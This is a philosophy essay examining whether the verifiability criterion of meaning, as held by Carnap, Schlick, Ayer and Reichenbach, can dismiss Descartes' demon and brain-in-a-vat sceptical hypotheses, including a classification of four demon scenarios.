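# Verificationism and the Cartesian demon: can the verifiability criterion of meaning rule out radical scepticism?

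## The demon argument and the verifiability criterion

Radical scepticism is the view that nobody knows anything, or anything much, about the world outside their own mind. The usual case for it starts from a sceptical hypothesis, a story in which our experience is just as it is but most of our beliefs about the world are false. Verificationism is a family of views, at its height in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, that tie the meaning of a sentence to the observations that could bear on its truth. This gives verificationists an unusual reply to the sceptic. If no experience could count for or against a sceptical hypothesis, they need not refute it, because on their view it is neither true nor false. Whether the reply works depends on how the sceptic argues and what the verificationist holds about meaning, and philosophers have stated both in more than one way.

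### Descartes' demon and the brain in a vat

In *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes tries to withhold assent from every opinion that leaves room for doubt, hoping to find something certain to build on. The senses sometimes mislead us about small or distant things, but that gives him no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe. Dreams do give him a reason, because he has often been convinced that he was by the fire when he was lying undressed in bed, and he can find no sure sign that separates waking from sleep.

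The possibility that one is dreaming does not seem to cast doubt on simple arithmetic, since two and three make five whether one is awake or asleep. To call such beliefs into doubt as well, Descartes supposes that an all-powerful God might make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Such a God might also have arranged things so that there is no earth or sky, though everything appears just as it does now. Since God is supposed to be good, Descartes then attributes the deception to "some malicious demon", omnipotent and cunning, and resolves to think of himself as having no hands, eyes, flesh or blood while falsely believing that he has them.

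Descartes does not think the demon likely. He grants that his old opinions are very probable and that it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. He supposes the demon to keep himself from trusting those opinions again out of habit. He also thinks he can overcome the doubt it raises. A deceiver needs someone to deceive, so "I am, I exist" must be true whenever he thinks it, and from there he argues that God exists and that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. A reader who rejects the proof of God still needs another answer to the demon argument.

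According to the demon hypothesis, a powerful deceiver produces all our experience. The hypothesis now usually appears in a modern version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* describes a scenario in which its readers are, at this moment, brains connected to a computer program that perfectly simulates experience of the outside world. Both versions compete with the ordinary hypothesis that most of our experience is caused by the physical things it seems to show.

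### Two forms of the sceptical argument

A story about a demon is not yet an argument. One way to make it into one relies on closure, the idea that knowledge extends to whatever we competently deduce from it:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that no demon is deceiving me into thinking so.
2. I do not know that no demon is deceiving me into thinking so.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

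Duncan Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, states the principle behind the opening premise as follows. If someone has rationally grounded knowledge of one thing, deduces another from it, and comes to believe the second on that basis while retaining their knowledge of the first, then they have rationally grounded knowledge of the second too. For example, anyone who knows that the parcel came on Tuesday, and deduces that it did not come on Wednesday, knows that it did not come on Wednesday. It is hard to see how deduction could work otherwise. The premise about the demon is supported by the point that a victim's experience would be exactly like ours, so nothing in our experience seems to give us a basis for knowing that we are not victims.

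Pritchard presents scepticism as a paradox of three claims that each look right but cannot all be true: we cannot know that the sceptical hypothesis is false, ordinary knowledge requires us to know that it is false, and we have ordinary knowledge. We cannot determine by logic alone which claim to give up. Someone who is surer of having hands than of anything in the argument may reason from having hands to the conclusion that no demon is deceiving them.

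The other form of the argument concerns evidence, and takes its name from underdetermination, the situation in which the evidence does not settle which of two rival accounts is true:

1. My evidence does not favour the belief that I have hands over the demon hypothesis.
2. If I know that I have hands, my evidence must favour that belief over the demon hypothesis.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

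The premise about knowledge is hard to resist. Pritchard gives the example of a person who claims to know that she is seated while admitting that she has no better reason to think she is seated than to think she is standing. The premise about evidence draws on what philosophers call the new evil demon intuition. If two people have indistinguishable experiences, one in the ordinary world and the other deceived by the demon, it seems that the first cannot have better reasons for her beliefs than the second has for his.

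The closure and underdetermination arguments look alike, and for a long time few people distinguished them. Martin Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, traces the familiar closure form to Fred Dretske in 1970 and Robert Nozick in 1981, and the careful separation of the two arguments to work of the 1990s and 2000s. Many interpreters read Descartes as arguing from underdetermination. Pritchard argues that the closure principle is the more demanding. It makes ordinary knowledge depend on knowing that no demon is deceiving us, while the underdetermination principle makes it depend only on having better reason to believe that we have hands than that a demon is deceiving us. Better reason can fall short of knowledge, as when a detective has better reason to suspect the butler than the gardener without knowing that the gardener is innocent. A reply that shows only that the ordinary hypothesis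 is better supported may therefore answer the underdetermination argument but not the closure argument.

Smith thinks that the argument from evidence begs the question. The reason for accepting that our evidence does not favour the hypothesis that we have hands over the demon hypothesis is presumably that both are consistent with our experience. But if evidence could never favour one of two rivals while both were consistent with it, it could favour only what it entails, and only someone who is already a sceptic believes that. Smith's example is a fair die that he throws and that lands out of sight. Everything he can see is consistent with a six and with a number from one to five, yet he plainly has better reason to believe that it shows a number from one to five. A sceptic may answer that the demon hypothesis can include a full description of our experience, so that it entails that experience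 rather than merely being consistent with it. Smith replies that one can do the same with the die. The hypothesis "I have just seen a die roll out of sight, and it shows six" also entails his experience, but it is still less probable than the hypothesis that the die shows a number from one to five.

These examples refute the general principle, but they leave the sceptic a narrower complaint. Our existing knowledge of fair dice favours the lower numbers, and the sceptic will ask what similarly counts against the demon hypothesis. Everything we have learned about how often demons deceive people comes from the experience in dispute. An answer would have to show that the demon hypothesis deserves a low prior probability, the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence in question comes in.

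The verificationist rejects an assumption of both arguments, that the demon hypothesis could be true. If the hypothesis is meaningless, then "I do not know that no demon is deceiving me" does not describe a gap in anyone's knowledge, and there is no rival hypothesis for the evidence to favour or fail to favour.

### The Vienna Circle and Ayer

The philosophers who made this kind of reply famous belonged to the Vienna Circle or learned from it. Their movement is known as logical positivism or logical empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* describes a group of philosophers and scientists who met from 1924 to 1936, often weekly in term, under the nominal leadership of Moritz Schlick, who held a chair of philosophy at the University of Vienna. The regulars included the mathematician Hans Hahn, the social scientist Otto Neurath, Schlick's student Friedrich Waismann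 and, from 1926, the logician Rudolf Carnap. In 1929 Carnap, Hahn and Neurath signed a manifesto, *The Scientific World Conception*, which gave the group its public name. Carnap left for the United States in 1935. After Schlick's murder in 1936, a few members kept meeting for two more years, while others fled or emigrated.

English readers mostly met these ideas through A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), which he published in his mid-twenties after a short stay at the University of Vienna. In the preface, he says that he agrees most closely with the Vienna Circle and that, of its members, he owes most to Carnap.

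### The terms of the criterion

When the positivists called a sentence meaningless, they meant that it lacked cognitive meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that makes it true or false, apart from feeling or association. "The dog is dead" and "Poor old Rex has left us" differ in feeling, but the same fact would make both true. Thomas Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, points out that the positivists did not dismiss the other kinds of meaning as unimportant, but considered them no concern of logic. A demon story without cognitive meaning may therefore still frighten people.

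The Circle held that every sentence with cognitive meaning is either analytic or synthetic. An analytic sentence, such as "No bachelor is married", is true or false by meaning and logic alone. The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "The man next door is a bachelor", depends on how the world is. The Circle classed logic and mathematics as analytic and rejected Immanuel Kant's view that reason can establish some truths about the world by itself. Neither the demon story nor its denial contains a contradiction, so the story is not analytic. If it has cognitive meaning, it must be synthetic.

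Under the verifiability criterion, a synthetic sentence has cognitive meaning only if experience could count for or against it. To verify a sentence, in the strict sense, is to establish its truth by experience, as when one opens the fridge to see whether there is any milk. Many meaningful sentences cannot be strictly verified. "Arsenic is poisonous", for example, covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite series of observations can establish its truth. Observations can still confirm it, that is, raise its probability without proving it.

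The positivists disagreed about whether the criterion should require conclusive verification or only relevant evidence. Wittgenstein, whose conversations with Schlick and Waismann greatly influenced the Circle, held for a time that a proposition is meaningless if nobody could ever verify it completely. Schlick agreed, and concluded that laws of nature are instructions for forming statements rather than statements themselves. Ayer thought this a drastic way to save a bad principle. He held that no proposition about matters of fact can be more than probable, so a demand for conclusive proof would leave no meaningful statements of fact. He asked only whether some possible observation would be relevant to deciding the matter, and most of the Circle moved the same way from about 1931. The weaker requirement allows the laws of physics to count as meaningful statements. It also makes it easier for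 a sceptical hypothesis to qualify, since one possible observation that counted slightly for or against it would be enough.

None of the positivists required anyone to carry out the test. A sentence is verifiable in principle when a verifying observation is possible, whether or not anyone can now make it. Ayer's example, which he shared with Schlick, was that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take an observer there in 1936, but people knew what the observer would have to see. Carnap draws the same distinction in *The Meaning Criterion*, part of a short book of 1928. One can test "In the next room is a three-legged table" by going and looking. Nobody knows how to find a shade of red whose sight causes terror, but Carnap accepts a sentence about such a shade because anyone can describe what it would be like to come across it. He rejects "Jupiter sits in this cloud"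 when the speaker adds that no perceptual method, including looking at the cloud, could reveal the god's presence, which makes this Jupiter undetectable much as Descartes' demon is.

The criterion requires that verification be possible, but "possible" can be read in two ways. Schlick required that a verifying observation be logically possible, meaning describable without contradiction. Carnap came to require that the laws of nature allow it. Schlick thought the hypothesis that we survive death was meaningful, since one could verify it by waiting until one died. Uebel thinks it highly unlikely that Carnap would have agreed. A sceptical hypothesis whose victims might one day wake up, or die and learn the truth, could therefore be meaningful by Schlick's standard but not by Carnap's.

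### A criterion of meaningfulness and a theory of meaning

Uebel argues that what is often called "the" verification principle was two principles, with different authors and purposes. In 1928 Carnap proposed a criterion for sorting sentences that have cognitive meaning from those that lack it, without explaining what that meaning consists in. Wittgenstein, talking with Schlick and Waismann on 22 December 1929 and 2 January 1930, proposed a theory of meaning, on which the sense of a proposition *is* the method of its verification. Waismann published the formula in 1930, and for a year or two the Circle appeared to agree.

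The verification theory of meaning entails the verifiability criterion. If meaning consists in a way of verifying, a sentence that nobody could verify has no meaning. The criterion does not entail the theory, because a test for whether a sentence has meaning need not explain what meaning is. "There was a fox in the garden last night" satisfies the criterion if something, such as pawprints in the flower bed, would count in its favour. The theory also requires an account of the conditions under which the sentence would be verified, and it identifies the sentence's meaning with those conditions. Carnap could no longer hold the theory after 1935, when he came to distinguish sharply between the truth of a sentence and its verification, but he kept the criterion.

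The difference between the theory and the criterion matters to the demon argument in two ways. First, the theory entails the criterion, so any objection to the criterion is also an objection to the theory, but an objection to the theory may not apply to the criterion. Second, the two support different replies to the sceptic. The criterion alone implies only that a demon story is meaningless if no observation could bear on it. On the theory, sentences with the same method of verification have the same meaning, so someone who holds it might conclude that a demon world matching the ordinary world in every observable respect is the ordinary world under another description.

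The positivists applied the criterion to an older dispute, over whether the external world is real. *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* (2022) quotes the manifesto's verdict that claims on either side are meaningless because no one could verify them. Carnap had reached the same verdict the year before the manifesto, and Ayer passed a similar judgment on the assertion that the world of sense-experience is unreal. The brain in a vat became the standard example much later, helped by Hilary Putnam's 1981 argument that we could not be such brains, so applying the criterion to it extends what the positivists wrote. This extension needs its own argument, because "the external world is unreal" describes no particular arrangement of things, whereas a vat, a brain and a computer are physical objects, and a scientist standing beside them could see what was going on.

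## How the positivists dismissed the question of an external world

When Carnap, Schlick and Ayer dismissed the question of an external world, they were arguing against realists, who hold that physical things exist in their own right, and idealists, who hold that only minds and their perceptions are real. They were not writing about Descartes' demon. Friedl (2021), in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Young Carnap*, credits the popular form of the argument to Carnap's short 1928 book *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy*, which set out his meaning criterion. Friedl thinks the book inspired both Schlick's essay on the subject and Ayer's first chapter.

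### A dispute that no finding could settle

Carnap imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They will come back with the same answer. If there is a mountain, they will also agree about its position, shape and height, because geographers' methods for settling such matters do not depend on anyone's philosophy. Carnap calls what they have established the mountain's empirical reality. They disagree only when they speak as philosophers. The realist says that the mountain is real, in addition to having the properties they measured, while the idealist says that only their perceptions of it are real. Neither proposes an experiment that would support his view against the other's, and Carnap concludes that both views go beyond experience and have no factual content.

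Realism and idealism thus fail a standard that even the sentence about the terrifying shade of red meets. Their failure is more damaging because, as Carnap points out, the most liberal physicist or historian requires at least this much.

Ayer gives the example of a newly discovered picture that may be by Goya. The experts compare it with accepted Goyas, look for signs of forgery and search the records of the period. They may never agree, but each of them knows what evidence would support his view. Suppose that they then take up philosophy, and some maintain that the picture is a set of ideas in a mind while others maintain that it is objectively real. No evidence could now support either side. Ayer therefore dismisses this dispute because no observation could bear on it, not merely because it might never end. He does accept one related question, how to analyse statements that something exists,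 which he thinks logic can answer.

If the dispute is empty, the positivists have to explain why it seems not to be. Carnap observes that people have more in mind than they state. Someone who says that a bench is small may picture it as green, and could add that it is green, which would be true or false. But the remark may also call up a musical note or a cheerful mood, which cannot be facts about the bench. Carnap tentatively suggests that realism comes from feelings like these, such as the feeling that the mountain is unfamiliar and resists one's will. Schlick gives the same diagnosis in *Positivism and Realism* (1932), and adds that positivists have these feelings too but express them differently. The diagnosis presupposes that realism has no content, since a realist could have all the feelings Carnap describes and also be right.

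### What the positivists affirmed

Schlick wrote his essay in reply to a lecture by the physicist Max Planck, who had supervised his doctorate in Berlin. According to Shaffer's *Introduction* to a translation of the exchange, Planck thought that empirical science presupposes realism and would become purely subjective without it. Schlick answered that positivism, properly understood, does not deny the reality of physical things. He would call absurd any philosophy that implied that clouds and mountains were unreal, or that the chair by the wall stopped existing when he turned his back.

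Schlick explains what "real" means by describing how we check. To find out whether there is a castle in the park outside the city, we go and look. If someone asks whether it was also there last night, when nobody saw it, we can say that it was, because nobody could have built it since this morning and its condition shows that it has stood for centuries. "The castle exists independently of us" therefore has a testable meaning, and it is true. He says the same of atoms, whose existence physicists verify in principle just as anyone verifies that of a tree.

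Here Schlick relies on the verification theory of meaning, a stronger assumption than Carnap needs for his geographers. He holds that a statement about a physical thing means that certain experiences would occur under certain conditions, with no limit to the number of conditions. If a philosopher claims to mean something further by "external world", Schlick asks what would be different if the claim were false. He compares the claim to the hypothesis that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outward effect. Anyone who proposes this must admit that everything would be exactly the same without the nucleus, so Schlick thinks they have not told us what they are proposing. The same applies to both asserting and denying that there is a world behind experience. Schlick's reply to the metaphysician is "I don't understand you", and he insists that this is different from contradicting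 him.

Schlick even applies the test to the point where Descartes thought he had escaped doubt. Nobody can describe the conditions under which "My contents of consciousness exist" would be false, so Schlick concludes that Descartes gained no knowledge from his famous statement.

The same reasoning applies to other people's minds. Suppose two people look at green paper and agree on every comparison, such as that it is yellower than the carpet and bluer than the billiard cloth. The second person might still have the experience that the first would call red. Schlick says that no test could find this out, because even if their nervous systems were joined, one consciousness would only be comparing its own contents. He concludes that "They have the same experience" can mean only that their reactions agree. Carnap similarly thinks that "A is joyful" has the same theoretical content as a statement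 about A's expressions and behaviour. Schlick admits that most people find such views very hard to accept. Their reluctance is evidence against the criterion. Anyone who is sure that it makes sense to ask what another person feels, beyond how that person behaves, has reason to doubt the principle that the positivists also use to dismiss the question of an external world.

### Errors of the senses and total error

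The geographers are not deceived about anything, whereas Descartes began with the mistakes of the senses. Ayer deals with these when he discusses the assertion that the world of sense-experience is "altogether unreal". He grants that our senses sometimes deceive us, which he says happens when some sensations lead us to expect others that do not come. For example, a driver sees a pool of water on the road ahead but finds dry tar when she gets there. She discovers her mistake through further sense-experience, as people do with every such mistake. The errors we know of are therefore no evidence that sense-experience as a whole is mistaken. Ayer adds that no conceivable observation could tend to show this, presumably because any observation would itself be part of that experience.

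Schlick takes the same approach to illusions and dreams, which he says we distinguish from genuine perceptions by whether they fit with other experiences according to natural laws. When the physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, he was claiming more than that he had certain visual sensations, so others could refute him.

Ayer is right that ordinary errors are not evidence of total error, but it does not follow that total error is nonsense. An accountant finds a false entry in a ledger by comparing it with the receipts. If someone had forged all the receipts to match, the comparison would reveal nothing, but the entry would still be false. Ayer could reply that some possible observation, such as asking the suppliers, would expose the fraud, whereas no possible observation would expose total error. This difference is real, but Ayer also needs the verifiability criterion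 to conclude from it that total error is meaningless.

### The shared argument

The three philosophers share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A synthetic sentence has cognitive meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it.
2. "There is a real world behind our experience" and its denial are not analytic, so they have cognitive meaning only if they pass this test.
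3. No possible experience would count for or against either of them.
4. So neither has cognitive meaning, and neither is true or false.
5. Nobody can be ignorant of whether a sentence is true if it is neither true nor false.
6. So we are not ignorant of whether there is a real world behind our experience.

The last two steps direct the argument against the sceptic. To apply it to the demon hypothesis, one replaces the sentence about a real world with "A demon produces all our experience".

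If a sceptic tells the demon story so that no experience could ever expose the demon, he already grants that no possible experience would count for or against its existence. He infers that we cannot know whether there is a demon, while the positivist infers that there is nothing to know. They disagree about the verifiability criterion, so the positivist's case against this sceptic rests entirely on it. The examples of the mountain, the picture and the errors of the senses just support what he already believes. Another sceptic may claim only that our experience *so far* does not expose the demon. The positivist would then have to show that no later experience could expose it either, and the examples do not show that.

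Carnap defended the verifiability criterion by arguing that without it we could not keep out obvious nonsense. He lists expressions that get steadily worse, from the claim that an undetectable Jupiter sits in a cloud, through "This triangle is virtuous" and "Berlin horse blue", to "bu ba bi". If we accept the Jupiter sentence, he says, we will find it hard to draw a line further down the list without being arbitrary. The list does show that good grammar is not enough for meaning, but it does not show that a sentence must be testable to be meaningful. Someone could reject the virtuous triangle because triangles are not the sort of thing that can be virtuous, and still allow that an undetectable god might sit in a cloud.

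Schlick bases his argument on how we learn words. We explain words by means of other words until we reach some that we can explain only by pointing to something in experience. If we have no idea how to verify a sentence, he says, we cannot get from its words to possible experiences, and so we do not know what it states. Yet we learned "deceive", "cause" and "powerful" in ordinary situations, and the demon story is made up of such words. To dismiss the story, Schlick needs the stronger claim that each whole sentence must be connected with experience, even when every word in it is.

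Ayer argues that an empirical hypothesis is meant to provide a rule for anticipating experience, so a statement with no bearing on experience cannot be one. That seems a fair description of scientific hypotheses, but a sceptic has no obvious reason to accept that every claim about how things are must serve the same purpose.

### Choosing a language of things

Over twenty years later, Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) restated the dismissal as a point about language. To talk about a new kind of entity, people introduce new ways of speaking with rules for their use, which Carnap calls a framework. The simplest is the thing language, in which we talk about observable things and events in space and time. Some questions arise within it, such as whether there is a white piece of paper on my desk or whether King Arthur actually lived. Carnap calls these internal questions. We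 answer them by observation, using rules for what counts as evidence for what.

Philosophers also ask whether the world of things is itself real, which Carnap calls an external question. To recognise something as real in the scientific sense, he says, is to fit it into the system of things at some place and time, alongside the other things we recognise as real. The system has no place within itself, so the concept does not apply to it. Carnap suspects that people who ask the external question have a practical one in mind, whether to go on using the thing language. We could instead talk only about sense data, or stop speaking altogether. Most of us never made the choice, because we picked up the thing language as children.

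There can be good reasons for choosing the thing language. Carnap holds that experience confirms its efficiency for most everyday purposes, but he thinks this only makes the language advisable to use and is not evidence that the thing world is real. The victims of a demon would find the thing language just as convenient as we do. This would not trouble Carnap, because he denies that accepting the language involves any belief in the reality of the thing world that the demon could make false.

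A sceptic who asks how I know that there is paper on my desk therefore gets an ordinary answer: I looked. If he asks why looking should count as evidence, he is asking about the rules of the thing language, and Carnap would tell him that he has to decide whether to use that language. This reply works less well for the brain in a vat. "Is my brain in a vat?" mentions only physical things, so it seems to be an internal question, and deciding to go on talking about physical things does not answer it.

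Carnap is also more guarded than he was in 1928. He says that nobody can formulate the thesis of the thing world's reality in the thing language "or, it seems, in any other theoretical language". On the parallel question of whether numbers are real, he concludes that we may suspect a pseudo-question unless philosophers supply a clear interpretation, which they could in principle do.

Friedl traces the 1950 distinction to Carnap's larger book of 1928, *The Logical Structure of the World*, and argues that the distinction owes less to verifiability than most readers suppose. In that book Carnap builds a single system of concepts, and a word has meaning only through its place in that system. A real mountain and a dreamed one have different places in it, because people can climb the real one and natural laws connect it with other things. If a philosopher applies the word "real" to the system as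 a whole, the word no longer marks any difference and so means nothing. This argument could hold even if the verifiability criterion failed. But it is more effective against "Everything is unreal" than against the demon, because a sceptic can avoid the word "real" and say that a demon causes his experiences. Carnap would have to show that "cause" loses its meaning there as well.

Friedl doubts that Carnap can stay neutral between realism and idealism. Carnap picks out the real things by their place in the laws that science accepts. A fictional science would pick out different things, so something has to single out the actual science. Friedl argues that this must be either a metaphysical fact of the sort Carnap rejects or an arbitrary choice. He acknowledges that the objection seems naive, but it matters for the demon scenario because physicists in a demon's world would also have a science,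 and by its standards their mountains would be real.

### Idealists and sceptics

Philosophers disagree about whether Carnap meant to answer the sceptic at all. Barry Stroud, among others, read him as offering a solution to the traditional problem of our knowledge of the external world, and criticised that solution. Others find this reading surprising, because Carnap wrote little about knowledge or certainty as such, and neither of his geographers doubts that the mountain is there. In his later work he put "knowledge" aside as a vague word, like "bald", and preferred to ask how strongly it is rational to believe a sentence. If knowledge has to be certain, he could agree with the sceptic that we know only analytic truths.

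In *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life, Wittgenstein calls "There are physical objects" nonsense, which sounds much like Carnap on external questions. Fogelman (2022), in *Beyond Doubt, Beyond Justification*, argues that Wittgenstein was addressing the idealist, not the Cartesian sceptic. The idealist accepts that there are tables and chairs but says that they depend on minds. He doesn't question any everyday statement, and Wittgenstein describes the further doubt the idealist thinks he has as an illusion.

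Fogelman then asks whether the same treatment would work on the sceptic. I can find out whether there are flowers in a field by smelling and picking them, and this may seem to work just as well if the field is part of a computer simulation. Fogelman concludes that the treatment fails, because some of our everyday beliefs are not about physical objects, and some of these would be false in at least some sceptical scenarios. For instance, I believe that my sister is fond of me, but if a demon had invented her, nobody would be fond of me in the way I suppose.

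Carnap's geographers can ignore their philosophical difference because it doesn't affect anything they found. But a sceptical hypothesis, by definition, makes most of our beliefs about the world false. This seems to me a serious obstacle to using the geographers against the demon. To treat the demon as Carnap treats idealism, one would first have to show that it only appears to conflict with our ordinary beliefs.

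### Waking life and dreams

Hans Reichenbach, who led a group of like-minded philosophers in Berlin, did not want to dismiss the question. Shaffer describes him, like Planck, as a realist about science. In the chapter *Impressions and the External World* of his book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) agrees that the question of whether external things exist needs correcting before anyone can answer it, but he objects to philosophers who cut it short. Some of them had proposed knocking the doubter's forehead against a wall to convince him that the wall was real. Reichenbach replies that the pain would be inside the man's body, while his question was whether anything existed outside it, so seeing the wall might have been more convincing.

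Reichenbach traces the question to the uncertainty of statements about physical objects. "There is a table in front of me" implies predictions, for example that a book will not fall if I put it down there. A concave mirror can produce an image that looks just like a table, and only further observations would reveal the difference. Since further observations could always contradict it, no statement about a physical object is ever certain. Nor can we refute one conclusively, because if the book falls, something may be wrong with the book. Philosophers in search of certainty retreat to "I see a table", which is true whether or not the table is there, and then have to ask whether anything outside them corresponds to what they see. Reichenbach thinks this desire to understand is as healthy as attending to everyday needs.

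Reichenbach then turns to dreams. We distinguish the world of dreams from the waking world and hold that no external things correspond to the first. He asks whether we can be sure that any correspond to the second. The waking world is more regular, but he does not find that convincing. He also doubts that we can settle the matter by stopping to consider whether we are awake, because people do this in dreams, decide that they are awake, and later discover that the decision was part of the dream. He concludes that asking whether the waking world is real is as reasonable as distinguishing waking from dreaming.

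Reichenbach's view conflicts directly with Schlick's. For Schlick, to call something real is to say that it belongs to a lawful pattern of experiences, so once we grant that waking life is regular throughout, no question about its reality remains. Reichenbach treats this regularity as evidence of its reality, which may be misleading.

Ayer and Reichenbach conflict less than they seem to. Reichenbach's dreamer passes every test he thinks of, then unexpectedly wakes up and learns that he was wrong. Someone who wonders whether the waking world is also a dream can therefore say that another awakening would settle the matter. That satisfies Ayer, who requires only that some possible observation be relevant, and Reichenbach, on his probability theory of meaning, does not require conclusive verification either. Ayer was attacking the claim that all sense-experience is unreal, including whatever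 we might experience after waking. A sceptic who allows for an awakening avoids his objection, but proposes a hypothesis that future experience could bear on.

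## Which demon hypotheses fail the test

Whether a demon story fails the verifiability criterion depends on both the story and the version of the criterion. Ayer would count a story that allows for an awakening as meaningful, but a sceptic could instead describe a demon whom nobody ever finds out, or something in between. The positivists also differed over how much evidence a meaningful sentence needs and whose evidence counts.

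### Four demons

Suppose a demon has been deceiving Anna since birth. The *confessing demon* will one day tell her so. In the modern version, surgeons will take her brain out of its vat, put it in a body and show her the empty tank. The *careless demon* will never confess, but he makes mistakes. He forgets what he put in a kitchen drawer, so she finds spoons in it one minute and candles the next. The *hidden demon* neither confesses nor makes mistakes, so Anna will never have an experience that she would not have had in an ordinary world. Someone outside could still see what he is doing, as a technician beside the vat can see a brain and cables. Nobody could observe the *undetectable demon* at work, wherever they stood and whatever senses they had.

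The story of the undetectable demon is a matched demon hypothesis, meaning that it gives every possible observation the same probability as the ordinary hypothesis does. The story of the hidden demon does this only for the observations Anna can make.

Whether the demon hypothesis fails the test also depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose "There is a cup on the table" counts as an observation statement. It is false if a demon has invented the table, so anyone who observes a cup on the table has refuted the demon hypothesis. No sceptic will accept that, because he doubts that Anna observes a cup rather than merely seeming to. In *Logical Content and Empirical Significance*, Ken Gemes thinks that relativising the criterion to a chosen set of observation statements is in the spirit of the later Carnap. A claim may then pass relative to one set and fail relative to another, as the demon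 hypothesis does. The positivist can dismiss it as untestable only if observation statements are about how things look, sound and feel, as Ayer first took them to be.

### How much evidence, and whose

The strictest version of the criterion accepts a sentence only if some set of observations would entail it. All four demon hypotheses fail this test. Even a confession would not prove that a demon had produced all Anna's experience, since the confession and the empty tank could belong to a further illusion. But Carnap (1936) argues in *Testability and Meaning* that "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" also fails, because, as with Reichenbach's table, nobody could check all the predictions the sentence implies. This version of the criterion is therefore no use against a sceptic, since it excludes ordinary sentences about physical objects as well as the demon hypotheses.

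Accepting conclusive refutation as an alternative helps only a little. If the demon did not confess at noon tomorrow, that would refute "The demon will confess at noon tomorrow", but no number of days without a confession would refute "The demon will confess one day". The lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) point out that no finite set of observations could prove or refute a sentence such as "For every question, there is an answer", which combines "every" with "some". "The demon confesses to every victim some day" has the same form, and it is easy to understand.

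Carnap therefore asks for confirmation instead of verification. He calls a sentence confirmable if we know what observations would confirm it, and testable if we also know how to make them. Anna can test for the careless demon by opening the drawer again. Finding candles where she left spoons would be evidence for the demon, though also for a brother who plays tricks. Finding spoons would be slight evidence against the demon. Most of us have opened many drawers without surprise, so we already have evidence against a demon that careless. The hypothesis of a confessing demon is confirmable but not testable, because Anna knows what a confession would be like but cannot bring one about.

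Only someone other than Anna could have evidence of the hidden demon. Uebel notes that verificationists could require a statement to be verifiable by somebody or other, or by its own speaker, hearer or reader. Ayer chose the second option in 1936, and often complained later that nobody discussed the difference. The hidden demon hypothesis passes if the technician's evidence counts and fails if only Anna's does.

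The undetectable demon hypothesis seems to fail the test no matter who looks for evidence, with the possible exception of the demon himself. A cunning deceiver presumably knows what he is doing. If his awareness counts as an observation, then he can verify that he exists, and Descartes' demon passes any test that accepts evidence from anyone. The table below ignores this awareness. Its last two columns require only some evidence for or against the hypothesis, not proof.

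| Hypothesis | Conclusive verification | Confirmation or disconfirmation | Verifiable by anyone in principle | Verifiable by the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confessing demon | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Careless demon | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hidden demon | Fails | Depends whose evidence counts | Passes | Fails |
| Undetectable demon | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
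| A sheet of paper on the table | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### The demon the sceptic needs

The closure argument needs the premise that *I* do not know that no demon is deceiving me, and the underdetermination argument needs the premise that *my* evidence does not favour the ordinary hypothesis. The hidden demon supports both premises. A technician could see Anna's brain in its vat, but that does not help her. Carnap mentions, as a rather trivial fact, that people can use others' observations only by learning of them through their own, for example by reading a report. If the technician's report could reach Anna, she would no longer be the victim of a hidden demon. So a sceptic does not need the undetectable demon. A positivist who accepts evidence from anyone has to admit that the hidden demon hypothesis is meaningful, and needs another reply to it.

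He might insist on Anna's own evidence, as Ayer did. Ayer counted observations that a person could make only in principle, such as those he would make on a trip to the far side of the moon. Anna can likewise imagine standing on the technician's side of the glass and looking at a brain in a vat, but it would have to be someone else's brain. If she were really outside looking in, the machine would not be producing all her experience. Ayer's version therefore does seem to exclude the hidden demon.

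The drawback of Ayer's version is that meaning varies from person to person. The technician can say "Anna is a brain in a vat", and his sentence is meaningful and true. When Anna wonders whether she is a brain in a vat, she seems to be wondering about the same thing he can see, yet her question has no cognitive meaning for her. Gilbert Ryle called this requirement "verifiability-by-me" and rejected it in 1936. According to Uebel, Ayer kept it because he always started from the sense-experience of one person.

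Schlick, in *Meaning and verification* (1936), attacks that starting point. We can describe a world in which I feel pain whenever someone injures my friend's body. In our world I feel pain only when my own body is hurt, but this might have been otherwise. A solipsist, who thinks that only his own experience exists, will reply that I would still be feeling *my* pain, only in my friend's body. Schlick answers that the solipsist has made "I can feel only my own pain" true by definition, so that "my" adds nothing to it. He concludes that experience in itself has no owner. If he is right, it is hard to see why the criterion should accept Anna's experiences and not the technician's.

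### Logically possible and physically possible

Schlick's essay replies to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who thought that the Vienna criterion ruled out too many questions. Schlick answers that, on his logical reading of "verifiable", the criterion excludes very little. "Rivers flow uphill" is meaningful because we can say what it would be like for them to do so. A sentence can be meaningful even if verifying it would require light to travel faster than it does.

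His most striking case is survival after death. He finds it easy to imagine watching the funeral of his own body and continuing to exist without one. Lewis objected that science could not test this hypothesis. Schlick thinks a scientific test is also logically possible, because the living might observe phenomena that the invisible existence of the dead would explain best, though these would have to be much more convincing than what happens at séances. Someone might say that the souls of the dead inhabit a "supercelestial space" where we could never perceive them. Schlick replies that this means something only if the obstacle is merely empirical, so that we can describe some way round it, even if no human being could ever take it.

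If the demon is somewhere and does something, we can describe an observer who would perceive him, even if the laws of nature forbid such an observer. He is then a hidden demon, and the story about him is meaningful. If the sceptic rules out every observation that anyone could describe, Schlick would say that the sceptic has failed to give the word "demon" a use in this story and is to blame for the resulting nonsense. On Schlick's version of the criterion, then, the only meaningless demon story is one in which no one could even describe an observation of the demon, and the brain in a vat hypothesis easily passes the test.

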